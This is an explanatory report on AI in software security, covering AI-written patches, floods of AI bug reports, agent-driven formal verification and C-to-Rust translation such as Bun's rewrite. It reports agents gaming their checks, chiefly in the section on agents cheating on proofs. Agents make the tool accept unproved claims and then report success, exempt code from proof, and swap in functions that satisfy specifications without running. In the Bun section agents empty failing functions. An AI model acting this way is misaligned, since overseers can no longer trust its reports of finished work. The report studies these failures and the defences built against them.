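A merged patch can still be faulty. Trail of Bits examined more than 130 merged changes from its own work and found 21 regressions, meaning things that had worked before and no longer did. That is roughly one for every six changes, even though engineers had reviewed the patches before maintainers saw them. Sixteen regressions affected what the software does, one made it slower, and four broke the build or the tests. According to the company, none weakened a security protection. Without a comparable figure for security patches that people write on their own, it is hard to say whether this is a bad record.

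1Password, which makes a password manager, tested the models with much less human help. Its researchers chose six recently disclosed flaws that took changes in several places to fix properly, including one in the Linux kernel and one in Chrome. One of the researchers told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that they wanted severe flaws less than two months old so that the models would not remember the published fix.

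In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch each flaw in three setups: a single attempt, repeated attempts with a validator, and free exploration. They used nine prompts with information of varying accuracy for each flaw, and ran every combination 20 times. They excluded 400 of the resulting 6,480 patches because the model seemed to have looked up the real fix.

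Of the remaining patches, 26.0% removed the flaw without doing other damage. Another 20.1% removed it but changed the program's behavior, for instance by rejecting valid input along with malicious input. The other 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or did both. Accurate guidance raised the share of clean fixes to 31%, and wrong guidance about the cause or the remedy lowered it to 15%. More than a third of the patches that removed the flaw were fragile. In Spring AI, a software framework, the models often filtered dangerous characters out of user input when they should have replaced the unsafe component that processed it, and a new attack might get around such a filter.

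The study drew harsh criticism. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* objects that the automatic grader was wrong about one time in three and that the researchers had no human baseline. It also points to two cases in the study where maintainers themselves shipped faulty fixes, in the Linux kernel and in the web server freenginx. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, lists arithmetic errors, faulty diagrams and neglect of earlier research. Trail of Bits says the benchmark misrepresents AI patching, though as OpenAI's partner it has an interest in the question. 1Password has since acknowledged that its constraints may have limited what the tools could produce.

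The 26% figure is a poor estimate of how often AI patches fail in general. The difference between patches written with accurate guidance and those written with wrong guidance is more believable, because the same grader judged both groups. This difference also means careless triage makes the patches worse.

Even if the study is taken at face value, a good AI patch costs only about $10 to generate, assuming one attempt in four is good and each attempt costs less than $3. The difficulty is telling the good patch from the three bad ones, and the usual tests are a weak guide. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that AI tools can stop a crash without fixing the underlying bug, and that benchmark scores often miss the difference.

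Ordinary programming has the same problem. METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes for a well-known coding benchmark and found that many that passed the benchmark's tests would not have been merged. The maintainers rejected changes that failed at their main purpose, broke other code or were badly written. Their judgments were also noisy, since they approved only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged.

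### What maintainers receive

Software projects began complaining about AI-written security reports in 2025, when most were worthless. Since the spring of 2026, maintainers have faced a flood of reports about real flaws, according to Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). OpenSSL, which encrypts a large share of internet traffic, went from about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. In May, Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same tools kept reporting the same flaws. In *Triaging the AI Horde* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026), a maintainer of Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, describes personally handling 20 to 40 reports a week, nearly all AI-written.

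The best-documented case is curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on a vast number of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in January 2026 because of a flood of poor AI-generated reports, and curl later paused its intake of security reports as well. Stenberg has since come to value AI tools for finding flaws, which makes his view of Glasswing more credible. On November 6, he said he had received 45 reports from Glasswing and analyzed 34 of them. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low severity.

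At least 56% of the reports Stenberg checked were therefore wrong, compared with 6% of those Anthropic's outside firms examined. Part of the difference may come from unchecked reports. In October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 of these to maintainers who asked for them in bulk, and it released a scanner that lets projects request a search and triage the results themselves. The firms also decide whether a bug exists, while a maintainer like Stenberg decides whether it breaks a promise the project makes to its users. curl has also had years of scrutiny, so it may have fewer serious flaws left to find than most projects.

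Maintainers welcome some AI-assisted reports. Trail of Bits quotes one maintainer whose project had gone through a security audit the year before and many AI audits since. Patch the Planet still found nine new vulnerabilities in the project in four days, and the maintainer rated its reports above all others received that year. Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, but the maintainer gave specific reasons: the reports included a correct way to reproduce the flaw, a clear explanation and an accurate account of its impact.

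Several coalitions now try to sort reports before they reach maintainers. Chainguard, which supplies secured versions of open-source software, leads Athena, a coalition of about two dozen companies. Its security chief told Poireault that banks had found flaws with AI that they weren't equipped to fix. According to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026), Athena had processed over 20,000 findings and developed more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects by late June. It plans to merge duplicate reports and send them to maintainers in batches. Akrites, which the Linux Foundation launched at about the same time, sets up a shared team to respond to security incidents and a standard procedure for disclosing flaws.

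A clearing house can spot duplicates that no single finder could, because it receives private reports from many members. It will work only if the main finders join, and a shared store of unfixed flaws would be a valuable target for attackers. Athena also intends to rebuild affected projects as hardened versions before a flaw becomes public, so that it can supply a fix without waiting for the maintainer. Until the project accepts the change, however, somebody has to keep the two versions in sync.

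### The labor that is still scarce

In May, Anthropic said that finding flaws had become far easier and that the bottleneck was the human capacity to triage and report them and to design and deploy patches. Labor limited the search for flaws a few years ago, but by this account it no longer does. Further savings in the search would mostly increase the number of flaws waiting to be triaged and patched.

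Agents could probably take over most of the work of reproducing findings, with people checking a sample, since the outside firms that now spend skilled time on it confirm 94% of the findings. Trail of Bits has released tools that let agents develop patches and look for regressions, which could shrink its own backlog of findings without patches.

Deciding whether to accept a patch is harder to speed up. It takes someone who knows why the program behaves as it does, usually from years of working on it. A project may have only a few such people, and new volunteers can't replace them quickly. Company security teams seem to run into a similar limit. In a survey by ProjectDiscovery, which sells security tools, half of the respondents said hiring more people would not fix their backlog of unverified findings, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability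 findings*.

Agents can save maintainers time by attaching a working patch and new tests to each bug report. But tests cover only the behavior somebody thought to write down. Most open-source projects have no precise statement of what the whole program should do, so a maintainer still has to read the patch and judge whether it has changed something users rely on.

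## Proving that software does what it should

Formal verification starts with a specification, which states what the software should do in a language with an exact mathematical meaning. Most software projects lack one. A small program called a proof checker then checks a proof that the software meets the specification, accepting it only if every step follows from the earlier ones. Unlike tests, which run a program on some inputs, a proof covers every possible input, so it can rule out flaws that nobody thought to look for.

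### A small example

A bank ledger serves as an illustration in work by Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*. The program has one function that creates an account, one that checks whether an account exists and one that looks up a balance. The specification covers new accounts:

*For every account number and every ledger, if the account does not exist yet, its balance right after someone creates it is 0.*

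Suppose the ledger is a list of account numbers and balances. Creating an account adds an entry with a balance of 0 to the end of the list, and looking up an account returns the balance in the first entry with its number. For any ledger in which the account doesn't already exist, the proof is that no earlier entry has its number, so the lookup finds the new entry and returns 0.

Now suppose a programmer changes the code so that a closed account stays on the list with a mark next to it. The existence check skips marked entries, but the lookup doesn't. If a closed account held 50 and a new customer gets the same number, the lookup finds the old entry first and returns 50. Tests would probably miss this, because few testers would start from a ledger with a closed account on it. The checker rejects the proof at the step that goes from "the account doesn't exist" to "no entry has its number",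 because the second no longer follows from the first. Rewriting the proof won't help, since the claim is now false.

### Why proofs suit automation

Engineers have verified programs far larger than this ledger, but it took them years. The best-known is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. According to Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C code in 2009, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of code. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) also gives about 20 person-years, but for about 10,000 lines of code and over 100,000 lines of proof. The line counts probably differ because they include different files.

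The other landmark is CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it translates programs correctly. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) puts CompCert's development time at roughly 20 years as of 2026. This is calendar time, so it doesn't show how much labor the project took. A February 2026 post by the verification company Theorem Labs, *lf-lean*, surveys large verification projects. The median project verified about 2,558 lines of code per person-year, compared with about 435 for seL4 by Kleppmann's figures.

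Most of what people write in such a project is proof. By one count, seL4's simplest specification has only about 3,000 lines. The work also requires rare skills, and Kleppmann guesses that a few hundred people in the world can do it. But nobody has to collect samples, run machinery or wait for a permit, and the proof checker can test each attempt with little effort, so a wrong attempt wastes little of an agent's time. Many agents can also work at once. The proof of a large program consists of thousands of lemmas, smaller statements that lead up to the main one, and the proof of each lemma depends on what the other lemmas state, not on how they were proved.

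### What agents can prove

Until recently, AI systems proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in test collections for Coq, a widely used proof assistant now called Rocq. Kan and colleagues tested Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, a coding agent that had not been specialized for proofs. Their main target was Iris, a library for reasoning about programs in which several threads share memory. A single lemma in Iris can take an expert days. The researchers deleted the proofs from its four core modules, left the statements in place, and cut the agent off from the internet and the project's history. Whenever the checker rejected a proof, the agent received the error and the part that remained to be proved, and could retry up to 30 times.

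The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in about 380 hours of model time, 79% of them on the first attempt. It also proved all 217 lemmas that the researchers took from RustBelt, which uses Iris to verify parts of Rust's standard library.

The original Iris proofs are public, so the model may have seen them in training, but Kan and colleagues report that the agent's proofs differ from the originals except where a proof is trivial. The agent also proved 72 lemmas that volunteers had not yet carried over to Lean, a newer proof assistant, although Coq versions of that material exist. A more important limit is that experts had already chosen the definitions and broken the argument into manageable lemmas. How they break it up seems to matter, since the agent succeeded on its first attempt 90% of the time in the Lean version, which divides the same material into smaller lemmas, and 76% of the time in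 the Coq version.

Cheaper models can do part of this work. Small models trained on the existing proofs of seL4, combined with older proof-search software, proved up to 77.6% of a test set of seL4 theorems (He et al.). The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 proved all 40 lemmas in an easy file, though it took about seven times as long as Opus, and it often failed on lemmas that needed more than about fifty lines of proof (Kan et al.).

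Ye and colleagues' benchmark, Vero, is harder because agents must write both the program and the proof and find the intermediate lemmas themselves. The researchers converted 43 software projects into Lean, 30 from Python and 13 from languages made for verification, with 2,705 specifications in total. Agents had 90 minutes per project. In a second version, they received finished code and only had to prove the specifications. A project counted as solved only if the agent proved every specification, since the code may violate an unproved one.

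| Model | Projects solved, code and proof | Projects solved, proof only | Specifications proved, code and proof | Cost per solved project, code and proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 | 87% | $106 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 43 | 10 of 43 | 60% | $248 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 of 43 | 6 of 43 | 65% | $464 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 43 | 2 of 43 | 47% | $317 |

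Ten projects were not solved by any model in either version. One was a smart contract, a program that holds money on a blockchain. This contract works like a piggy bank. All eight runs proved the same 17 of its 23 specifications and failed on the same six. The 17 concern a single call to the contract, for example that only the owner can smash the piggy bank. The other six must hold after any sequence of calls, for example that the balance the contract records matches the money it holds. To prove these, an agent has to find an invariant, a property that is true at the start and stays true after every call, and the agents were bad at this. Time also limited at least the Claude models, which were still writing proofs when the 90 minutes ran out.

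Stronger models can now solve nearly all the tasks in older tests of single functions. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 solved 95% of 423 such tasks when allowed 50 model calls for each. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system, built around Anthropic's Fable 5 model, that settled all 189 tasks in one well-known collection and 597 of 600 in another. The same paper introduces harder tasks, made by having an agent write Rust solutions to programming puzzles and translating these automatically into Lean. Proofs about the translated programs must handle practical details, such as numbers that grow too large for the space the program reserves for them. With 30 minutes for each statement, the system proved 1,054 of 2,000, or 52.7%. The task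 generator writes some false statements on purpose, so the other 47.3% may not all be failures.

### How much labor agents save

In all of these tests, people or a separate agent had supplied the specifications. Tobias Philipp of secunet, a German security company, had the agents that wrote the code write the specifications as well. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp 2026) describes the result, a collection of about 78,000 lines of security software that includes encryption, secure network connections and a messaging client. The agents ran on GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8, and worked in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for verification. SPARK's proof tool divides the proof into small obligations, for instance that a program never reads past the end of a list, and automatic solvers settle nearly all of them. The collection passed all 49,280 obligations, of which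 about 5,000 belong to a component that a person had written. Philipp gave directions and reviewed the results but wrote none of the agents' code or proofs.

Most of these proofs show only that the program never makes certain errors while running, such as using memory it hasn't filled yet. This is the case for the network protocols and the encryption schemes meant to withstand quantum computers. The proofs for the hash functions, AES encryption and the X25519 key exchange show that the program computes the right result.

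Philipp reports that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less labor than verifying by hand, based on one component, an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM. A junior developer took about six weeks, or 240 hours, to write and prove a comparable version, while Philipp spent about six hours supervising the agents, a 40-fold saving. Including the time he spent on review and on preparing instructions for the agents reduces the saving to about 20-fold. He calls the comparison illustrative only, and it covers one developer and a proof that rules out only run-time errors. Even a saving a quarter as large would make verification affordable for many more projects.

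Theorem Labs used AI agents to translate *Logical Foundations*, a textbook with 1,276 formal statements, from Rocq to Lean and to prove that each translation means the same as the original. It claims a speedup of more than 350 times. The agents completed 97% of the statements unaided. Six very hard statements held up the rest. People solved these in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the remainder.

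The 350-fold speedup depends on an estimate of how long people would have taken. Theorem Labs estimates 2.5 person-years for 215,000 lines of proof, based on a median rate of 2,558 lines a year. But that rate counts lines of verified code, not lines of proof. At that rate, 215,000 lines would take 84 years, while the 6,000 lines of the original text would take roughly 2.5. The 15 hours also leave out the work of building the system. The speedup should not be applied to ordinary software.

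The more useful part of the project may be how it avoided writing specifications. A translation is correct if the new version means the same as the old one, so Theorem Labs had to define correctness only once for all 1,276 statements. The same definition can work for other Rocq projects. The approach could also work for other changes that should preserve a program's behavior, such as making it faster or reorganizing its code.

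### What a proof leaves open

The ledger's specification has a gap, because a lookup function that returned 0 for every account would satisfy it. Ye and colleagues reduce such gaps by writing several specifications that constrain each function in different ways, but somebody still has to think of those specifications.

Philipp's collection had two flaws of this sort. FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and the agent's program packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. In the program for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, the agent swapped two fields in the formula that generates the encryption keys. Both programs passed every proof obligation because no obligation covered these properties. Philipp found the first flaw by running the standard's published examples, which pair inputs with correct outputs. He found the second when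 the SSH program connected to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, and the first encrypted message failed.

Tests against independent examples and implementations are therefore still necessary. Philipp also suggests that standards bodies publish their technical standards in a form that proof tools can read, which would have turned the FrodoKEM error into a failed proof. This would help most for encryption and network protocols, which have detailed standards, and hardly at all for a company's internal software.

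A specification can also be wrong. After people had reviewed Vero's specifications, Ye and colleagues asked agents to try proving that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference program violated it. The team confirmed 38 faulty specifications in 9 of the 43 projects. In one case, two specifications required different results for the equals sign. This is a good use of cheap research labor, because the checker can verify a proof that a specification is faulty as easily as any other proof. But the method only finds specifications that are false or contradictory, so it misses those that are absent or are true but irrelevant.

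Specifications seldom cover speed, and agents exploit this. One Vero project assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The usual method is fast but hard to reason about. Three of the four model configurations replaced it with a program that tries every possible assignment. This made the proof much easier, and all 19 specifications passed. With 20 workers, the new program would have to compare more than two quintillion assignments. Someone has to read the code, or at least time it, to notice how slow it is.

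A correct program can still leak secrets through how long it takes to run. If a program compares a password letter by letter and stops at the first wrong one, an attacker can measure the delays and guess one letter at a time. Proofs about a program's results don't cover its timing. Philipp used two testing tools, TIMECOP and dudect, to look for timing leaks in his encryption code, and the agent had to pass these tests as well as the proofs. Tests can miss leaks, and he thinks proving that there are none would be a worthwhile next step.

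Finally, a proof usually concerns the code a programmer reads, but a computer runs the machine code a compiler makes from it. Nobody has verified the compiler that Philipp used, so a bug in it could undo what his proofs establish. CompCert, a verified compiler, removes this weakness for C, but verification projects can rarely be combined this way. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* describes dozens of incompatible mathematical definitions of C, so a proof made with one often can't build on a proof made with another. Galois, which specializes in verification, wants the field to agree on shared definitions that reach from source code through compilers and operating systems down to the hardware. Much of this is laborious proof work that agents are good at. Agreeing on the definitions is harder to automate, because research groups would have to give up their own.

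### Agents that cheat on proofs

An agent that can't prove a statement may change the statement. In the ledger example, it could add the condition that the ledger is empty. The proof would then pass but establish almost nothing. A checker can't detect this, because it compares the proof only with the statement it is given.

Agents do such things without anyone asking them to. While working on ML-KEM, another encryption scheme, Philipp's agent inserted a command that makes the proof tool accept a claim without proof, and then reported success. After Philipp forbade the command, the agent marked many parts of the code as exempt from proof. He couldn't forbid exemptions altogether because code that communicates over a network sometimes needs them, so a person has to check each one. *Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) describes an experiment by the programming-language researcher Arnaud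 Spiwack in which an agent once duplicated his entire program to avoid proving that a revision was correct.

The main remedy is to prevent the agent from changing the statement it has to prove. Ganguly and colleagues freeze everything in the file up to and including the statement, so the agent can change only the proof. A second agent writes the statements beforehand, so the proving agent can't choose easy ones. Kan and colleagues check after every attempt that the agent hasn't removed or weakened the lemma. Vero's grader copies the agent's work into a fresh version of the project and allows only three axioms, which are claims that the checker accepts without proof.

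That last rule led to the rejection of 368 results. Many used a shortcut in which Lean's compiler evaluates a claim instead of its proof checker. This isn't always deceptive. In one case that Ye and colleagues examined, the claim was true and the command was a normal part of Lean. But such a result depends on the whole compiler being correct, and the compiler is a much larger program to trust than the checker.

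During Vero's development, an agent got past all of these rules with a more elaborate trick. In a program for finding shortest paths, it defined the function as "whatever answer the specification requires", without any method for computing it, and attached a real algorithm for the computer to run instead. The proof was valid, but it was about a function that never ran. Tests would not have revealed the swap either, because the real algorithm matched the reference program on 20,440 test cases. The grader now rejects any submission that uses the feature that made this possible. Ye and colleagues point out that the trick would defeat every specification with exactly one right answer, however carefully written. Defenses like this will probably need regular updates as agents find loopholes that the designers missed.

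Spiwack recommends a simpler precaution for people who work with agents directly, though he admits he didn't follow it himself. They should keep the few statements that matter in a separate place with only short proofs around them. A reader can then easily see a changed statement, which they would usually overlook among thousands of lines of new proof.

### Whether verification will become common

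Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He argues that most developers skip it because bugs cost them less than proofs would, partly because users bear much of the cost. AI makes proofs cheaper and also more necessary, since people would rather not review all the code it writes. He expects that developers will eventually write a specification and ignore the code beneath it, as they already ignore the machine code that a compiler produces. He suspects that by then, habits will hold verification back more than technology will.

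Spiwack, who wrote his doctoral thesis on proving programs correct, tried this way of working in 2026. He wrote specifications for a small SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, and left almost all of the code and all of the proofs to an agent. This was much faster than writing the program and its proof by hand, but slower than writing the program alone. The solver's main invariant took about 50 lines, and he left parts of it out at first, so the agent spent a long time on claims it couldn't prove. The part that reads the input had no useful specification. He estimates that the proofs cost about a hundred times as much to generate as the program. The final proof file had more than 7,000 lines that he didn't understand, and when the agent got stuck he couldn't tell why.

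This was one person's experiment on one small program that he could easily have written without help, but it tests Kleppmann's prediction fairly directly. Both men think AI is making proofs cheaper, and they differ on whether people can stop reading the code. On that question the evidence favors Spiwack, because someone who had read only the specifications would have accepted the program that tries every assignment.

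Whether Philipp or Spiwack is right about the cost depends on the software. Teams have been willing to pay for handwritten proofs of operating system kernels and encryption libraries, so Philipp's saving is the relevant figure there. For an ordinary application, the alternative is no proof at all, so verification is still an extra expense. That could change over time, because Spiwack found that the agent was good at repairing proofs after a program changed. Those repairs have long been one of the most expensive parts of verification.

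Verification will therefore probably spread first where the specification is clear and stable, independent tests exist and one program has many users. According to F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a guide to the F* verification language, agents have already written a verified implementation of TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures most web traffic, and a verified memory manager for the OCaml language, each with more than 100,000 lines of code and proof. The TLS program can exchange data with OpenSSL, and the memory manager can replace the one in a particular version of OCaml. Both have passed tests but are still far from wide use.

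For such software, the scarce labor is now deciding and checking what to prove. Preparing one Vero project took a person between several hours and a few days, although this included checking the translation into Lean. The agents then had 90 minutes. AI can help draft specifications, as Kleppmann suggests, but only someone who knows what the program is for can confirm that a draft is right. This is hardest for old programs, because the people who knew have often left. Old programs can still get a more modest guarantee, that they never misuse their memory. This rule is the same for every program, so nobody has to write a separate specification for each one, and languages such as Rust enforce most of it without any proof from the programmer.

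## Rewriting old code in safer languages

A memory error happens when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Dan Wallach, who manages DARPA's research on translating old code, gives a C example in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*. The program sets aside eight bytes for a password and keeps a flag nearby that records whether the password was right. It copies in whatever the user typed without checking the length. If the text is too long, the excess overwrites the flag, and the program prints "Welcome!" to someone who doesn't know the password.

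Other memory errors come from using memory at the wrong time. For example, a program may give back a piece of memory and later use it again by mistake. By then the memory may hold data that an attacker chose.

Wallach says roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Windows and the Chrome browser exploit memory-safety errors. C and C++ require the programmer to track the length and lifetime of every piece of memory correctly, and one mistake in millions of lines is enough to create a vulnerability. Tests often miss these mistakes because ordinary input fits in the memory set aside for it. The 70% figure applies to large C and C++ programs. MIT's *Memory safety is at a tipping point* (2025) applies it to software vulnerabilities in general, which is too broad because much software is written in languages that manage memory automatically.

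### What Rust prevents and what it leaves

Rust's compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that could use the memory after the owner has released it. Rust also stores the length of each list and stops a program that tries to read past the end. In a Rust version of the password program, the text takes up as much memory as it needs, so the program rejects an overlong password as incorrect.

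Both versions still have the correct password in the code, where anyone who gets hold of the program can look for it. Rust doesn't prevent logic errors like this. Log4j, a logging library with a flaw that let attackers into US state government networks in 2021, is written in Java, which is also memory-safe. A program that stops at an error is still out of service. Wallach traces an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025 to a Rust program that stopped because a value it needed was missing.

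Programmers can also mark a block of Rust code as unsafe, which allows operations that the compiler can't check. They need this to call C libraries or control hardware, but a mistake in an unsafe block can corrupt memory just as in C. According to *Mitigating False Positives in Static Memory Safety Analysis of Rust Programs* (2026), 25–30% of the packages on Rust's public registry contain at least one unsafe block.

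Moving a program to Rust doesn't necessarily make it safe. An older tool, c2rust, translates C by fixed rules and produces unsafe Rust that keeps the original's memory errors. Newer tools clean up this output, but *C-to-Rust Fallacy* (2026) warns that they focus on reducing the amount of unsafe code and often neglect the effects on security.

### How an automated translation works

DARPA's TRACTOR program, short for "Translating All C to Rust", began in June 2025 with six teams. It aims to produce Rust code that matches the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer's work (DARPA, *Translating All C to Rust*). One team, from four universities, received $5 million (Barrett-Wilt, 2025, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*). MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the teams' tools.

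Intel's team has published its tool, IDEAS, and *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes how it works. Conventional software first splits the C program into functions, data structures and global variables, and sorts them so that each piece comes after the pieces it depends on. A language model then translates one piece at a time. It receives the Rust code that the piece relies on and examples of C code that uses the piece, because C often doesn't show what kind of data a block of memory holds.

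The compiler checks each translation under a setting that forbids unsafe code, and the model tries again if the check fails. IDEAS then puts the new piece into the old C program, behind a thin wrapper that lets Rust and C exchange data, and runs the tests on the combined program. If a test fails, the model retranslates the piece from scratch. Once every piece is in Rust, the tool removes the wrappers, which contain unsafe code.

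Arvinte and Cornelius tried this on 80 test projects from Lincoln Laboratory, each with 150 to 3,000 lines of C. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced translations that passed all their tests for 75 projects when it had test results to guide it, and for 73 when it didn't. GPT-5.4 did so for 70 with test results and 63 without. Some projects have only one test, so passing can be weak evidence that a translation is correct.

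They also translated a much larger program, the roughly 112,000-line command-line example of the version-control library libgit2. This time they deliberately left out the tests, to see whether a developer could repair the result cheaply. The Rust version compiled without any unsafe code. Its help command worked, but the command that shows who last changed each line of a file crashed immediately. The model had also left some file functions empty, which the compiler accepts. A developer working with an AI agent needed eight hours and about $6.50 of model use to get that command working correctly and the project's benchmark script running. Other commands may still behave differently.

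### Checking a translation against the original

A computer can easily check a translation by running the old and new programs on the same input and comparing the results, but many translation tools do this badly. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) surveyed 34 tools that use language models and retested the 11 that had published both the original and translated programs in runnable form. All 11 had released faulty translations. The retests found 160 defects, 93 of which caused wrong results or crashes on ordinary input.

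One translated program, which prints the end of a file, printed the last three lines when asked for the last three bytes. Another should have computed n(2n − 1) but computed n². It had passed two automatic checks, one of which was set up so that it never reached the comparison.

The tools' own checks had accepted 86 faulty translations. In 81 of them, the check had never compared the programs on an input that would have revealed the fault. Faults appeared in 6 of 286 translations from one tool and 48 of 305 from another, and a third tool had defects in three of the four programs Hassnain tested. His tests caught between 20% and 91% of the errors he planted, depending on the tool, so more defects probably remain. At least one of the translators used GPT-4o, an old model. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but a better model doesn't fix a check that leaves out the inputs that would reveal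 a fault.

AI can also write the missing tests. Arvinte and Cornelius had Claude Mythos Preview write them for 68 small C libraries. On average, the tests for a library exercised 88% of the branches in its code and cost about $13. They guided the translator as well as expert-written tests did. The team hasn't shown that this works on programs with millions of lines.

A translator shouldn't preserve every behavior of the original program. A faithful copy of the password program would still let strangers in. In *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*, Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026) leave inputs that trigger such behavior out of the automatic scoring and assess them separately. They consider a silent change in behavior the worst way for a translator to handle these inputs, but say the best way is unclear. They also found that one team's translation contained a safe function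 that nothing used, because an unsafe wrapper did all the work itself. Counting safe functions would have made that translation look safer than it was.

Wallach thinks that evidence that the translated code behaves the same as the original is harder to produce than the translation, and that developers won't give up their C code without that evidence. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes a tool, still in development, that is meant to provide it as a mathematical proof.

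### What a rewrite costs

Wallach quotes an unsourced industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of code would cost $1 trillion. In *The Great Refactor*, Bradley and Sastry propose a far cheaper project that would rely on AI. A new nonprofit would move 100 million lines of important open-source code to Rust before 2030 for $100 million, with the US government paying $50–75 million.

One large rewrite helps show whether such prices are realistic. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, in Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and now employs him. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that he moved Bun's 535,496 lines to Rust in 11 days with an early version of Claude Fable 5. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

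| Rewrite | Lines of old code | Cost | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry estimate | 1 billion | $1 trillion | $1,000 |
| The Great Refactor (proposed) | 100 million | $100 million | $1 |
| Bun, model use only | 535,496 | $165,000 | $0.31 |
| libgit2 example, first translation only | 112,000 | about $2,500 | $0.02 |

AI probably saves less than the $1,000 figure implies. Sumner thinks porting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. Even at $500,000 per engineer, that would have cost less than $3 a line. The industry estimate may be for software that needs much more testing and certification, or it may be too high.

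The two lowest figures leave out most human work, and the libgit2 translation didn't work until someone repaired it. Bradley and Sastry, by contrast, budget about $70 million for staff and $5 million, or five cents a line, for AI services. At Bun's rate, the AI services alone would cost $31 million, although falling prices could close much of that gap.

Checking the translations is the weaker part of the plan. The budget covers 15 Rust engineers for this work. Over five years, each would have to approve about 5,300 lines every working day, far too many to read carefully. Bradley and Sastry themselves say that human review has become the main bottleneck, so the plan depends on automatic checks much better than those Hassnain tested.

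The project could still pay off. Bradley and Sastry assume that a flaw costs $3,000 to fix, that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, and that an attack costs $4.8 million on average. Each flaw avoided would then save about $27,000, and removing roughly 3,700 memory flaws would cover the whole budget. These savings come only if users switch to the new versions, and Bradley and Sastry admit that many organizations are slow to update.

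### What broke in Bun

Sumner spent about three hours with Claude on a guide for turning Zig patterns into Rust, and agents recorded how long each piece of data should live. After a trial on three files, as many as 64 agents worked at once, and two other agents reviewed each change. At first, the agents kept undoing each other's work. The first full draft didn't compile, and sorting out its structure revealed about 16,000 errors. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some agents emptied the functions that caused errors, so he told the reviewers to reject such workarounds. He merged the port on May 14, 2026, once it passed Bun's whole test suite.

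The port introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has since fixed. Several came from code that looks alike in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Zig always runs an instruction placed inside a certain kind of check, while Rust omits the equivalent check, and any instruction inside it, from release builds. The port had put a necessary step inside such a check, so a feature for updating web pages during development worked in test builds but broke for some users. Another regression came from a placeholder number that reduced how many file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that real projects exceeded.

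Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objects in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that Sumner shipped a million lines nobody had reviewed. He asks why, if the tests were good enough to show that code was correct, they had missed so many bugs in the Zig version. Sumner says he read a lot of the code himself. He also didn't rely on the tests alone, since Rust's compiler rules out many of the memory errors that they had missed. But about 4% of the new code is in unsafe blocks, where the compiler's guarantees don't apply. Critics also say that Bun's developers altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass, according to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*. Sumner has said that no tests were skipped or deleted, but that doesn't address whether any were altered.

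The Bun team announced the first stable release on August 20 (*Bun 1.4*, 2026), more than three months after the merge. Shortly before the release, Piirainen complained of repeated missed dates and more than 5,000 proposed changes awaiting a decision (*Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*). The release also included many new features, so the port doesn't explain the whole delay. Later updates fixed 202 issues (*Bun v1.4.1*) and 166 issues (*Bun v1.4.3*), but the release notes don't attribute these issues to the port.

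The Rust version of Bun did benefit users. In a test by Prisma, which runs its customers' programs on Bun, the old version's memory use grew until the system killed the process. The Rust version stayed below about 118 megabytes.

It isn't clear how many other projects could repeat this. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely thinks it takes a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite and a willingness to spend heavily on AI. Bun's suite makes over a million checks, and because it is written in TypeScript, it could test both versions unchanged. Old C libraries often have no such test suite and no motivated engineer who knows the code that well.

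### Who would maintain the new code

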